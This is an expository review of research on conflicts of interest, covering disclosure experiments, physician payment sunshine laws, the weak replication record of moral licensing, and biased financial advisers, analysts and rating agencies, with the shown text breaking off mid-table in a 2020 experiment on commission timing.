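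A physician who recommends an expensive drug usually has an excuse. The drug may suit the patient, and if it fails, neither of them can easily tell whether the advice was biased or the patient was unlucky. Cain and Banker add that the physician may sincerely believe in the drug, so a remedy that deters liars might do nothing about her bias. Church and Kuang had themselves acknowledged that penalties would have less force where bad advice is hard to identify.

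The objection is a good one, but part of it also applies to the original experiments. The private estimates show that the coin-jar and house-price advisers mostly knew they were exaggerating. The dot-counting advisers even knew the exact answer, and disclosure still backfired when they could not refuse the conflict. The effect of disclosure seems to depend on whether the client can catch the adviser. None of these experiments shows how disclosure affects an expert who believes her own biased advice. She feels no guilt for disclosure to relieve, but she might check herself less carefully once she has warned the client.

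Cain was also defending his own experiments, which gave him a career incentive to find fault with the others. The article's disclosure statement lists no conflicts of interest.

### Laws that publish payments to physicians

US states began requiring disclosure of drug companies' payments to physicians at different times, so researchers can test the effect of disclosure outside the laboratory by comparing how prescribing changed in each state.

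The early state laws seem to have had little effect on prescriptions of cholesterol drugs and antidepressants, according to research by Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues reported in Medical Economics. In 2009 Massachusetts went further and required a public, searchable database of payments. In *Regulating Conflicts of Interest through Public Disclosure and Social Image Incentives*, Chao and Larkin (2023) followed 5,312 physicians over four years and found that those in Massachusetts cut their prescriptions of marketed drugs relative to similar physicians elsewhere. But the heaviest prescribers did not respond. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Chao and Larkin concluded that influencing such physicians might take outright bans on payments.

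*Let the Sunshine In*, by Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda, used insurance claims to study the same law. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that prescriptions of cholesterol drugs, antidepressants and antipsychotics all fell relative to those in neighbouring states. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* summarises an earlier version of the study, which found that prescriptions fell for both generic and branded drugs. That is puzzling if disclosure only reduced bias towards promoted brands, because some patients should then have switched to generics. Physicians may have become more cautious about prescribing in general, or fewer sales visits may have meant fewer reminders to treat these conditions.

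The federal Sunshine Act extended payment disclosure to the whole country. *The Impact of Physician Payment Sunshine Act on Physician Prescribing Behavior* compared six northeastern states that were new to disclosure with three that already had their own laws. In the six states, Medicare claims for brand-name drugs fell by 8% and spending on them by 13%, relative to the other three, with no significant difference for generics. This looks more like a reduction in bias towards brands. But the data start only in 2013, a year before publication began, so it is hard to check whether prescribing in the two groups was already diverging.

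Publishing the payments did not clearly reduce them. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* covers about 50,000 physicians and 16 brands of diabetes drug, and finds no significant change in average monthly payments after the data went online. Payments may even have risen for the more expensive drugs. Researchers usually can't see payments made before a law requires disclosure, but Chen, Levonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Do Payment Disclosure Laws Affect Industry-Physician Relationships?*, used records that drug companies had released under legal settlements. Later work by Chen and colleagues, cited in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, found that payments in states with public disclosure fell for physicians who accepted less than $100 but rose for those who accepted more. Publicity may therefore deter physicians who accept an occasional lunch but not paid speakers,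 who also influence their colleagues' prescribing.

These laws are consistent with the coin-jar result because they work differently. A physician who knows a newspaper or an employer may look her up can turn down the lunch, as the dot-counting advisers could turn down the conflict. If she accepts, she doesn't have to tell each patient, so she has less reason to think the patient has been warned.

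In *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest*, Rose, Sah and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised field experiment to test the laboratory claim more closely, telling patients directly about physicians' industry conflicts. They concluded that disclosure is no panacea if it is meant to help patients account for a physician's possible bias when making decisions.

### When disclosure helps and when it harms

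Disclosure is most likely to help when experts can avoid the conflict and care how others see them, and most likely to harm when they can't avoid it and an inexperienced client can't tell good advice from bad. Cain expects disclosure to work better for institutional investors and experienced lawyers, who deal with conflicted advisers often enough to learn how much to discount their advice. But expertise doesn't guarantee that people will adjust for a conflict. Maderer (2019), in *Study*, describes research in which scientists reviewing papers for a journal gave the same recommendations whether or not they saw the authors' conflicts of interest.

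A second opinion can help, but only under demanding conditions. In the last experiment of the 2011 article, as Loewenstein and colleagues describe it, clients barely discounted a single piece of conflicted advice, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if the conflicted advice was clearly biased and they received both pieces of advice at the same time and knew which adviser had the conflict. A patient who hears a second opinion weeks later, from a doctor whose interests she doesn't know, meets few of these conditions.

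The pressure to comply is easier to reduce. Sah and colleagues found that people felt less pressure when they learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser, when they could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. A hospital could therefore send patients written notice of the conflict before the appointment and let them go home before deciding on treatment.

Disclosure can also do harm when the expert's advice is sound. A patient who learns of a conflict may distrust good advice and refuse a treatment she needs. Sah and Feiler (2020) point out that research had largely overlooked how disclosure affects the relationship between adviser and client in such cases.

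Cain, Loewenstein and Moore did not want to abolish disclosure. *A study of house prices* (2010) quotes them as saying that its benefits may outweigh its risks if people can understand it and nobody treats it as a substitute for eliminating the conflict. For example, a surgeon paid for each operation still has a conflict after she discloses it. Her hospital could eliminate that conflict by paying her a salary instead.

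## Moral licensing and how it fared under replication, 2001 to 2025

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that disclosing a conflict of interest eases the adviser's conscience. They drew on research in which people who had just done something good then behaved worse. Most of that research concerned prejudice, charity and green shopping rather than professional judgment. It has held up less well than the finding it was supposed to explain, that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure.

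### Hiring decisions after a show of fairness

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, some Princeton students judged five sexist statements about "most women", for example that most women are not really smart. Others judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. On average, students rejected 4.15 of the five "most women" statements and 2.49 of the "some women" statements. A third group saw no statements. All 200 students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to bargain with building contractors, and said whether the job suited a man or a woman better.

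On a seven-point scale, 4 was neutral and higher numbers meant a preference for a man. Men who had judged the statements about most women averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for those who had judged the milder versions and 4.6 for those who had seen none. Another 39 men, who only rated how ambiguous the statements were, showed no effect, so reading sexist remarks alone did not produce it. Women showed no effect either, perhaps because the statements annoyed them.

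In the second experiment, 132 students first chose among five applicants for a consulting job. The strongest applicant was a white man for some students, and a white woman or a Black man for others. The students then considered either the cement job or a police job in a town where the officers told racist jokes. Those whose strongest applicant was a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a white person for the second job, 4.8 against 4.4 for the others. The students seem to have treated choosing the applicant with the best grades as proof of their virtue, though it is weak evidence of it.

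The third experiment tested whether the audience has to know about the good deed. Some students made their second decision for a new experimenter, who they believed would not see their first. They favoured a white officer about as much (4.8) as students who dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students who had chosen a white man for the first job (4.2). Monin and Miller concluded that the good deed works at least partly by reassuring people about themselves. But the experiment had only 30 students in three groups.

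### Credits, credentials and consistency

Psychologists have explained licensing in two ways. Suppose an auditor turns down a client's gift on Monday and approves a doubtful valuation on Friday. In the credit explanation, refusing the gift earns her moral credit, and on Friday she uses some of it to offset an act she knows is wrong. In the credential explanation, refusing the gift convinces her that she is honest, so the approval looks to her like an honest judgment. The first explanation fits deliberate bias better, and the second is closer to self-serving bias.

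The two explanations should be distinguishable. Credentials should help most when the second act is open to interpretation, while credits should also offset clear misconduct. The later meta-analyses show that the evidence so far doesn't separate the two.

People also often do the opposite and follow one good act with another, which psychologists call moral consistency. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1979 experiment in which people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Sometimes the same task has produced both results. In 2009 Sachdeva and colleagues reported that people who wrote about themselves using words such as "generous" gave less to charity, while Aquino and colleagues reported that people who wrote about their own moral traits became more helpful. A theory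 that allows for both outcomes explains little unless it can predict which one will occur.

### From a moderate effect to a doubtful one

Sachdeva and colleagues had only 14 to 17 people in each group. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken and colleagues, 2014) repeated those experiments with 105 and 150 Dutch students and then with 940 Americans online. None of the three attempts produced licensing. About half of the participants ignored the instruction to write about themselves, which weakened the test, but excluding them did not produce licensing either.

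Moral licensing appeared better supported in the wider literature. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average *d* of 0.31. The studies averaged about 81 participants each, but a two-group experiment needs roughly 160 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Most of the studies were therefore too small to detect the effect reliably, even if it was real.

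One large replication did succeed. Many Labs 3, in which many laboratories ran the same experiments, found a small licensing effect among 3,134 participants, with a *d* of 0.15. Ferguson and colleagues compare this with 0.87 in the original study. That figure seems to cover only the men, since Monin and Miller's printed statistics for men imply a *d* of about 0.88, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

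Other studies failed to find the effect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the second Princeton experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity (*d* between 0.02 and 0.08). For gender it was reversed (*d* between −0.50 and −0.38), so people who had first had the chance to hire a woman were less inclined to favour a man. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* reports that recalling past green behaviour did not reduce support for a green energy policy among 1,765 people.

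In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues drew studies at random from the literature, to avoid the criticism that they had picked weak ones, and reran them online with two and a half times as many participants. The researchers included Don Moore, who had helped run the coin-jar experiment. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% consistency and 72% neither. If the effects are as small as the replications suggest, the typical original study had only an 11% chance of detecting one.

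### How publication bias inflates an average

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to submit, and journals to publish, results that support a hypothesis more readily than results that don't. It can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose good deeds have no influence on later behaviour, and forty laboratories each compare 20 people who did a good deed with 20 who did not. With groups this small, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. About one laboratory in forty will find a difference that large in the predicted direction by chance. If journals publish only that study, the published effect will be at least that large. If they also publish four studies whose results average zero, the mean will still be about 0.13.

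Researchers can add to the problem by stopping an experiment as soon as the result becomes significant, or by reporting only the measures that worked. They can do this without committing fraud or even realising they are doing anything wrong. A researcher who wants a publication has a career incentive to find her favourable analysis convincing.

Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, checked the data behind the 2015 meta-analysis and a larger one from 2017. They found that the 2017 meta-analysis included one study twice, with effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when the correct figure was about 0.5. After they removed errors and duplicates, the remaining 76 effects averaged 0.27. They then corrected for publication bias in two ways.

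Their first method relies on the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance. If journals filter out non-significant results, small published studies will on average report larger effects than big ones. The method fits a line through this pattern to estimate the effect that a perfectly precise study would find, which came to −0.05. The second method estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published and adjusts for the missing studies, which gave an effect of 0.18.

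Neither estimate is very secure. The first method can correct too much, particularly when researchers have massaged their results. The second assumed that journals favour only results that reach the usual threshold for significance, but some published licensing studies had presented results just short of it as support. When Kuper and Bott allowed for that, in an analysis they had not planned, the second estimate also fell to about 0.05 or lower. The margins of error of the two main estimates overlap between 0.06 and 0.16, a range that includes the Many Labs 3 result.

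### Whether anyone is watching

Many of the failed replications took place online, where participants answer alone. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* that the replications failed for this reason. On their account, licensing depends on reputation. Someone whom others have just seen behaving well can commit a small lapse without losing their good opinion, but a person who is alone has no reputation to rely on.

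The meta-analysis covered 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and classified each experiment by how closely other people observed the participants' choices. One experiment could contribute several effects, and some gave too little information to classify. The corrected figures below average the results of 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about publication bias.

| Participants' situation | Effects | People | Average *g* | Corrected *g* |
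|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not observed | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Others present, or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicitly observed | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

If the corrected figures are right, licensing is a moderate effect when people are watched and close to nothing when they are not. But the estimate for people who were watched, 0.51, has an interval from 0.00 to 0.79, and the studies behind it averaged only about 50 people. In a study of that size, a difference must be about 0.57 to reach significance, so selective publication alone could produce a similar average. Rotella and colleagues found only weak signs of publication bias in this group, though eleven effects are too few to show it clearly. They also compared existing experiments, which differed in other ways besides observation.

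The third Princeton experiment is weak evidence against the reputation account. The effect persisted when a different audience saw the second act, but each group had only about ten students. A large experiment could settle the matter by randomly varying whether the person who sees the second act also saw the first.

Rotella and colleagues also checked whether licensing was stronger when the second act was ambiguous, as the credential explanation implies. The uncorrected average effects were 0.27 for highly ambiguous acts and 0.18 for plain ones, but the difference was not significant. However, coders rated the ambiguity, and participants may have seen the same acts differently.

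Earlier meta-analyses had included only studies in which researchers predicted licensing, which tilted the sample in its favour. Ferguson and colleagues instead gathered 217 effects from 31,242 people who had done, recalled or imagined something good, regardless of what the researchers predicted. Licensing appeared reliably only when researchers measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25). The opposite effect, consistency, appeared reliably only when people who had agreed to a small charitable request then received a larger one (*g* = 0.44). Ferguson and colleagues conclude that no existing theory readily explains this pattern.

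### Announcing a conflict and feeling virtuous

An expert who discloses a conflict of interest to a client acts honestly in front of the person she will advise. This resembles the one situation in which licensing may be more than a product of publication bias, and exaggerating afterwards would be the kind of bad act for which Ferguson and colleagues found licensing. Audiences do make allowances for a good record. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* cites research in which people condemned a hit-and-run driver less if they knew the driver had helped the homeless.

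Some experts may even disclose a conflict of interest to gain moral license for biased advice. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that people who expected to do something that could look racist first tried to show that they were not racist. An adviser who plans to push a product hard might likewise volunteer her conflict. The disclosure would then accompany bad advice without causing it.

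Moral licensing doesn't explain the coin-jar advisers well. They were anonymous, and the experimenters printed the disclosure for them, so they had done nothing good and nobody was watching them. The advisers in the lottery experiment did face the person they advised, but disclosure made them only slightly more likely to recommend the worse lottery. Advisers may instead have thought that a client who has been warned is responsible for his own choice. That excuse doesn't depend on the adviser's good character, so the failed replications of licensing don't count against it. They also don't undermine the finding that advisers exaggerate after disclosure, because licensing is only one explanation of it.

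The corrected estimate of the licensing effect is about zero for an expert who privately feels virtuous. Volunteering at a free clinic on Saturday probably does not make a physician more likely to favour a sponsor's drug on Monday. The same caution applies to claims that AI companies judge their products less carefully because they see themselves as safety-minded. Rotella and colleagues call the evidence on self-image inconclusive because few experiments were designed to test it. An expert can have a bias blind spot whether or not she has recently done anything good.

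If consistency is stronger than licensing in some settings, a small honest step could also help. A physician who has agreed to disclose her speaking fees might be more willing to give them up when her hospital later asks. The experiments on charitable requests that Ferguson and colleagues analysed suggest this, but nobody in them had to give up an income.

### Fabricated data in research on dishonesty

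Small samples and selective publication are enough to explain why the licensing effect shrank, but related research on everyday dishonesty also included fabricated data. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled out a form more honestly if they signed it at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of the paper's experiments. Data Colada separately told Harvard of evidence of fraud in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a business professor there and a co-author of the 2012 paper. *Harvard’s Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered* (Simmons, 2024) compares the original and posted files for one of the four studies and shows which values were changed to produce the published result. Gino denies the allegations. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, and in November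 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider her claim for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

None of the experiments described above on auditors, physicians, bargaining or disclosure comes from the 2012 paper or is among the four studies. The closest link is Max Bazerman, who co-wrote the 2012 paper and several of the works on auditors, but the fabrication findings concern different data. The Princeton licensing experiments are not among the disputed studies either.

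## Financial advisers, analysts and rating agencies: pay, careers and belief, 2003 to 2021

The advisers in the coin-jar experiment privately knew that they were exaggerating. Working professionals' private beliefs are harder to discover, but people in finance leave unusually good evidence of theirs when they invest their own savings and buy their own houses. An adviser who recommends expensive funds to her clients but keeps her own money in cheap ones probably knows the cheap ones are better. If she holds the expensive funds too, she probably believes in them, though not necessarily because of her pay.

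### Trained clients in Boston

Many advisers charge their clients no direct fee and earn their income from commissions on the funds they sell. Actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments they expect to do well, charge more than index funds, which copy the market. Finance research suggests that the average investor should choose index funds.

In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained shoppers posed as people who wanted help with their retirement savings. Some wanted to chase funds that had recently done well, a mistake that benefits advisers by generating sales. Others held a lot of their employer's stock or a sensible mix of cheap index funds, neither of which earns an adviser anything. The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that were profitable for themselves. They also pushed active funds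 on clients who already had cheap, well-diversified portfolios.

Schoar (2015), in *Middle Class Economics Forum*, reports that the study covered more than 250 visits in and around Boston. Advisers encouraged index funds in only 7.5% of the visits and strongly pushed active funds in 50%. When they mentioned fees, they usually played them down. Advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first, gave better and less biased advice than those registered only as brokers. But whether advisers have this duty is partly their own choice, so it may attract better advisers as well as improve their advice.

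The visits show that advisers tended to favour products that paid them, but not whether they believed their own advice. Advisers might play down fees to make a sale, or because they sincerely think a good fund manager earns back the fee.

### Insurance agents in India

Bad advice is easier to identify in the Indian life insurance market. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole life and endowment policies combine life cover with savings. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, a 2013 draft by Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, compares two policies for a 35-year-old man who wants Rs 500,000 of cover for 25 years. The endowment policy costs Rs 25,186 a year for 16 years, and the term policy costs Rs 2,767 a year for all 25. If he bought the term policy and put the difference in premiums into government savings certificates that paid 8%, his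 family would have more protection every year, and his savings at the end would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy.

The agent earns much more from selling the endowment policy. One Indian bank capped first-year commissions at 35% of the premium for policies with savings and 25% for term policies. At those rates, an agent would earn roughly Rs 8,800 in the first year from the endowment policy above and Rs 700 from the term policy.

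The researchers sent trained customers on 823 visits to agents in two cities, according to IFMR LEAD, an Indian research organisation. When the customer needed affordable cover, only 5% of agents recommended term insurance alone, and 74% recommended whole life insurance alone. One agent asked a customer who wanted term insurance whether he was planning to kill himself, and another said term insurance was not for women. After the study, the researchers gave the three remaining trained customers money towards their own policies, and all three bought term insurance.

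Some agents may have believed what they said. They often argued that a customer who outlived the policy would have "wasted" his term insurance premiums, a mistake that buyers also make. The published version, by Anagol and colleagues (2017), adds a survey of agents that links the poor advice to limited product knowledge as well as commissions.

But the advice also changed with the circumstances of the sale, which ignorance doesn't explain. Agents were more likely to recommend the wrong product to customers who seemed to know less. When a customer needed term insurance but leaned towards whole life, agents were about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation if he mentioned having talked to another agent. So at least some agents knew enough to give better advice when they might lose the sale.

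A new rule required agents to disclose their commissions on unit-linked policies, which invest part of the premium in the stock market, from July 2010. Agents then recommended these policies much less often and recommended whole life insurance instead, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Like the dot-counting advisers who turned down a conflict they would have to disclose, the agents avoided disclosure, but they did so by switching to another conflict. The rule gave an agent who sincerely thought unit-linked policies were best no reason to change her mind, although she may have expected customers to refuse them once they saw the commission. The study compared visits shortly before and after the rule took effect, so other changes at the time could have contributed.

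Many agents may not have had a firm opinion for incentives to bias. Their advice depended about as much on what a customer had heard about a product as on what he needed, even when correcting him would have earned them a higher commission. This suggests that they mainly wanted to close the sale and thought contradicting the customer would make that less likely.

### Advisers' own portfolios

*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses data from the personal accounts of Canadian advisers and their clients. The 2018 draft covers two firms between 1999 and 2013, with 488,263 clients and 3,276 advisers who kept their money at their own firm. The advisers had no fiduciary duty, earned commissions on the funds they sold, and could recommend funds from any company.

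| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets in index and similar passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average annual fee of the funds they bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Average past-year performance rank of the funds they bought (100 is best) | 60 | 63 |
| Share of an ordinary account traded in a year | 34% | 52% |
| Annual return compared with passive investments of similar risk, after all fees and commissions | −3.2% | −3.0% |

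These advisers kept almost none of their own savings in index funds, as they presumably would have if they had recommended active funds only for the commission. The commissions they received on the funds they bought for themselves added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to their returns, far too little to make up for the poor performance.

Linnainmaa and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that advisers bought bad funds for show, so that they could tell clients they owned the same ones. Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if she chose to reveal it. The funds advisers bought only for themselves were more expensive and riskier than the ones they bought only for clients, whereas an adviser putting on a show would have chosen sensible funds when buying only for herself. The average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying her clients exactly.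 Putting on a show also costs more when an adviser has a lot of her own money at stake, yet advisers with relatively large portfolios invested more like their clients.

More than 400 advisers left the industry during the study, and nearly 90% of them kept an account at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to persuade, they kept buying active funds, with fees about as high relative to similar funds as before. They also traded even more than they had as advisers.

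Some experts in other fields treat themselves differently from their clients. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite Levitt and Syverson's finding that estate agents leave their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sell them for more. An agent gets only a small share of any increase in a client's price, so she gains by urging the client to accept an early offer. The way agents sell their own homes suggests they know that waiting can bring a higher price. The Canadian advisers' own investments did not suggest that they knew of better choices than the ones they recommended to clients.

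The similar portfolios don't rule out deliberate bias by some advisers. The similarity is mostly in the kinds of funds people bought, since advisers neither bought nor held about three-quarters of the funds their clients were buying. An adviser could believe in active funds and still choose the one that paid the highest commission. In the earlier *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), Linnainmaa and colleagues reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests, but attributed most of the differences in what advisers earned to differences in what they believed.

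### Selection, training and self-deception

The Canadian advisers seem to have been mostly sincere, but that doesn't show that commissions biased them. Commissions could have led them to persuade themselves that active funds were better, which would be self-serving bias. Their firms could have trained them to think so. Or people who already believed in active funds may have been more likely to become advisers and stay in the job.

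Commissions can raise the share of biased advisers through selection alone. Suppose 100 people become advisers, and half of them believe in active funds. The believers sell these funds with conviction. Most of the sceptics leave, either because they sell few and earn little or because they feel uncomfortable. After five years, 40 believers and 10 sceptics remain. The share of believers has risen from 50% to 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

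How advisers invested after leaving the industry can't separate these explanations, because people may keep a belief they first adopted for convenience. Better evidence comes from advisers who had been clients of the firm before they advised anyone. They barely changed how they invested when they started the job. The average past-year rank of the funds they bought went from 66.8 to 63.5, and the fees they paid fell slightly. If commissions or training had changed their beliefs, their investing should have changed too. Advisers' habits also stayed much the same during their first ten years in the job.

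This favours selection as the explanation over both training and self-deception on the job. Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest that people may become advisers partly because they believe in active management. The two firms did little to select believers, since they checked only that advisers had the required licence. Advisers also needed enough clients to stay in business. In any year, about 99% of those with more than 100 clients did so, compared with 81% of those with five or fewer. But advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves had, if anything, more clients than others, so clients weren't driving them out.

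However, the future advisers had already been exposed to commissions as clients of the same firm, and some may have worked there in another role, such as clerk. They could have learned to trust active funds from an adviser who was paid by commission. Many people who invest without an adviser also trust active funds, so the belief can arise without a financial motive. Researchers could test for self-deception more easily if they controlled when advisers learn how they will be paid, as later laboratory experiments did.

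In 2015 the US Council of Economic Advisers concluded that eliminating conflicted advice would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect a smaller benefit, because advisers who buy the same funds with their own money have no reason to change their advice when their pay changes. They are probably right about current advisers. But if commissions make it harder for sceptics of active funds to earn a living as advisers, abolishing commissions could slowly improve advice as more sceptics stay in the job.

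### Wall Street managers' houses before the crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, which is called securitisation. Many of the securities lost much of their value when house prices fell. A popular explanation was that people on Wall Street had seen trouble coming and sold the securities anyway because their pay rewarded it.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested whether mid-level securitisation managers expected house prices to collapse by looking at the homes they bought and sold in 2004 to 2006. A manager who expected a collapse could have sold her house and rented, or at least put off buying a larger one. On average, the managers neither timed the market nor showed caution. Some groups were particularly aggressive in increasing their exposure to housing.

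In the 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues found little evidence that the managers did better than people with no special knowledge of the market. They also found that real estate lawyers did better than the managers. So some sophisticated people outside the business seem to have judged house prices better or moved at luckier times.

A house is weaker evidence of its owner's beliefs than a fund, because the owner also lives in it. A manager with a growing family and a large bonus might buy a bigger house even if she was worried about prices. She could also have known that particular mortgages were bad without expecting a national crash, and so could have misled investors while feeling safe about her own home. Because the results are averages, they don't rule out a few people who knew better and did a lot of damage. The study therefore weakens the claim that securitisation managers generally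 foresaw the crash, but it doesn't show that they were honest about the loans they sold.

The evidence also doesn't show that the managers' pay caused their optimism. In the column *Distorted beliefs and financial sector*, Cheng and colleagues discuss wishful thinking and groupthink, either of which could have spread through a bank once prices began to rise. But rising prices also made many people optimistic who had never sold a mortgage security. If the managers were no more mistaken than everyone else, their incentives may not have contributed to their error, though people with their training should perhaps have judged better.

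### Analysts' recommendations and forecasts

Stock analysts give more direct evidence of deliberate bias, because they often publish a recommendation to buy or sell a company's shares at the same time as a forecast of its earnings. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, used both to separate sincere from strategic optimism.

Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share. One analyst strongly recommends the stock and forecasts $2.20. She may be too optimistic, but her recommendation and forecast are consistent. Another recommends it just as strongly but forecasts $1.90. His recommendation may attract small investors and please the company's managers, who may also welcome a forecast they can easily beat. If he believed his own recommendation, we would expect him to forecast higher earnings.

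Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this second pattern was common, and more so where analysts had stronger incentives to mislead. It was also stronger among affiliated analysts, whose firms typically do other business with the company, according to Long's (2014) summary for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts.

An analyst may sincerely combine a strong recommendation with a low forecast, either because they expect a poor year followed by rapid growth or because they think the shares are cheap even for a company with modest profits. But those reasons wouldn't explain why the combination appears more often when the analyst has a reason to mislead. The method could miss some deliberate bias, because an analyst who knowingly inflated both the recommendation and the forecast would look sincere.

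Other analysts were optimistic in both judgments. In an earlier version of the study, Malmendier and Shanthikumar attribute this sincere over-optimism to credulity or self-selection. An analyst may trust what a company's managers tell her, or may choose to cover companies she already likes. So some analysts believe their optimistic recommendations and others don't, and the average bias in recommendations can't show how many there are of each.

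### Promotions for optimism

Analysts also have career incentives to be optimistic. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts with their later job moves. More accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a prestigious brokerage firm. But among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus made better moves.

Optimism mattered more to an analyst's career, and accuracy less, when she covered companies whose shares her own firm had underwritten, or helped sell to investors. An accurate but pessimistic forecast about one of these companies could lose the firm business, so an analyst who wanted a better job had a reason to be optimistic even if nobody paid her for a particular forecast. Optimism also mattered more, and accuracy less, during the stock market boom of the late 1990s.

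Li and Xing (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts who published a low forecast with a high recommendation made less accurate forecasts, but that doing so helped them keep their jobs or avoid demotion the following year. Perhaps their employers knew that the forecasts were slanted and valued the slant because it helped business.

These career patterns don't show what the analysts believed. An ambitious analyst might feign optimism or gradually come to believe it. But a firm that promotes optimists will also promote sincere ones who would have written the same forecasts under any pay scheme, so its senior analysts could be both honest and biased. Linnainmaa and colleagues raise a similar possibility for financial advice, that firms could respond to bad incentives by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive products.

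### Raters who join the companies they rate

Credit rating agencies judge how likely companies and other borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, was more likely to promote accurate analysts and less likely to promote those who often downgraded companies. Analysts who were accurate and not too negative were about twice as likely to be promoted.

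Some rating agency analysts leave to work for a company they have rated. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. They found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, and that these ratings became less informative about the companies' ability to pay their debts. They found no evidence that the same analysts inflated their ratings of other companies.

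An analyst who had become too optimistic about credit in general should have rated other companies too highly too. The inflation appeared only in her ratings of the company about to hire her, so general optimism is unlikely to explain it. She may have raised the rating on purpose to please her future employer. She may also have admired the company, which could have led her both to rate it highly and to want to work there. Or the company may have preferred to hire someone who had always judged it favorably. The published ratings alone don't show which of these happened.

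Familiarity can have a similar effect without a job offer. *Rating Analysts* (2016) reports that analysts become more optimistic and less accurate the longer they cover a company. This fits the gradual moral seduction that Moore and colleagues described in auditors, though analysts may also just become less attentive over time.

The prospect of a better job can also improve judgment. In *The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019), Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts who might later work for the investment banks that underwrite the securities they rate. When the chance of such a job rose by one standard deviation, ratings became 38% to 44% more accurate, apparently because the analysts worked harder to impress the banks. Kempf warns that restricting these moves without changing other parts of analysts' pay could make ratings worse. But she also found some evidence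 that the prospect of a job had biased analysts, in line with Cornaggia and colleagues' results.

The prospect of a job at a bank can make the same analyst both more careful and more biased. She may rate most securities carefully to build a reputation, but rate a company too generously when it is about to hire her. Since 2010, US law has required agencies to disclose such moves and review the ratings involved. Taking an analyst off a company's rating as soon as she discusses a job there would prevent some inflated ratings and preserve her incentive to work hard, but it would not address bias in an analyst who is only hoping for an offer.

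## When the expert learns of the incentive: experiments on timing, 2020 to 2023

A financial adviser usually knows which products earn her a commission before she examines them, so it is hard to tell how she would have judged them otherwise. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen varied when advisers learned of the commission. Participants recommended one of two investments to a client and earned a $1 commission if they chose investment A. Some learned this before they saw the investments, and others only after seeing both. A control group got a fixed fee.

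Investment A had an even chance of paying the client $2 or $4, an average of $3. The researchers tested three versions of Investment B, each of which paid more than A on average.

| What B paid (even chances) | Client's expected loss from choosing A | Recommended A when they knew of the commission first | Recommended A when they learned of it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 or $7 | $1 | over 60% | 33% |
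| $2 or $6 | $1 | 53% | 25% |
| $5 or $7 | $3 | about 30% | about 30% |

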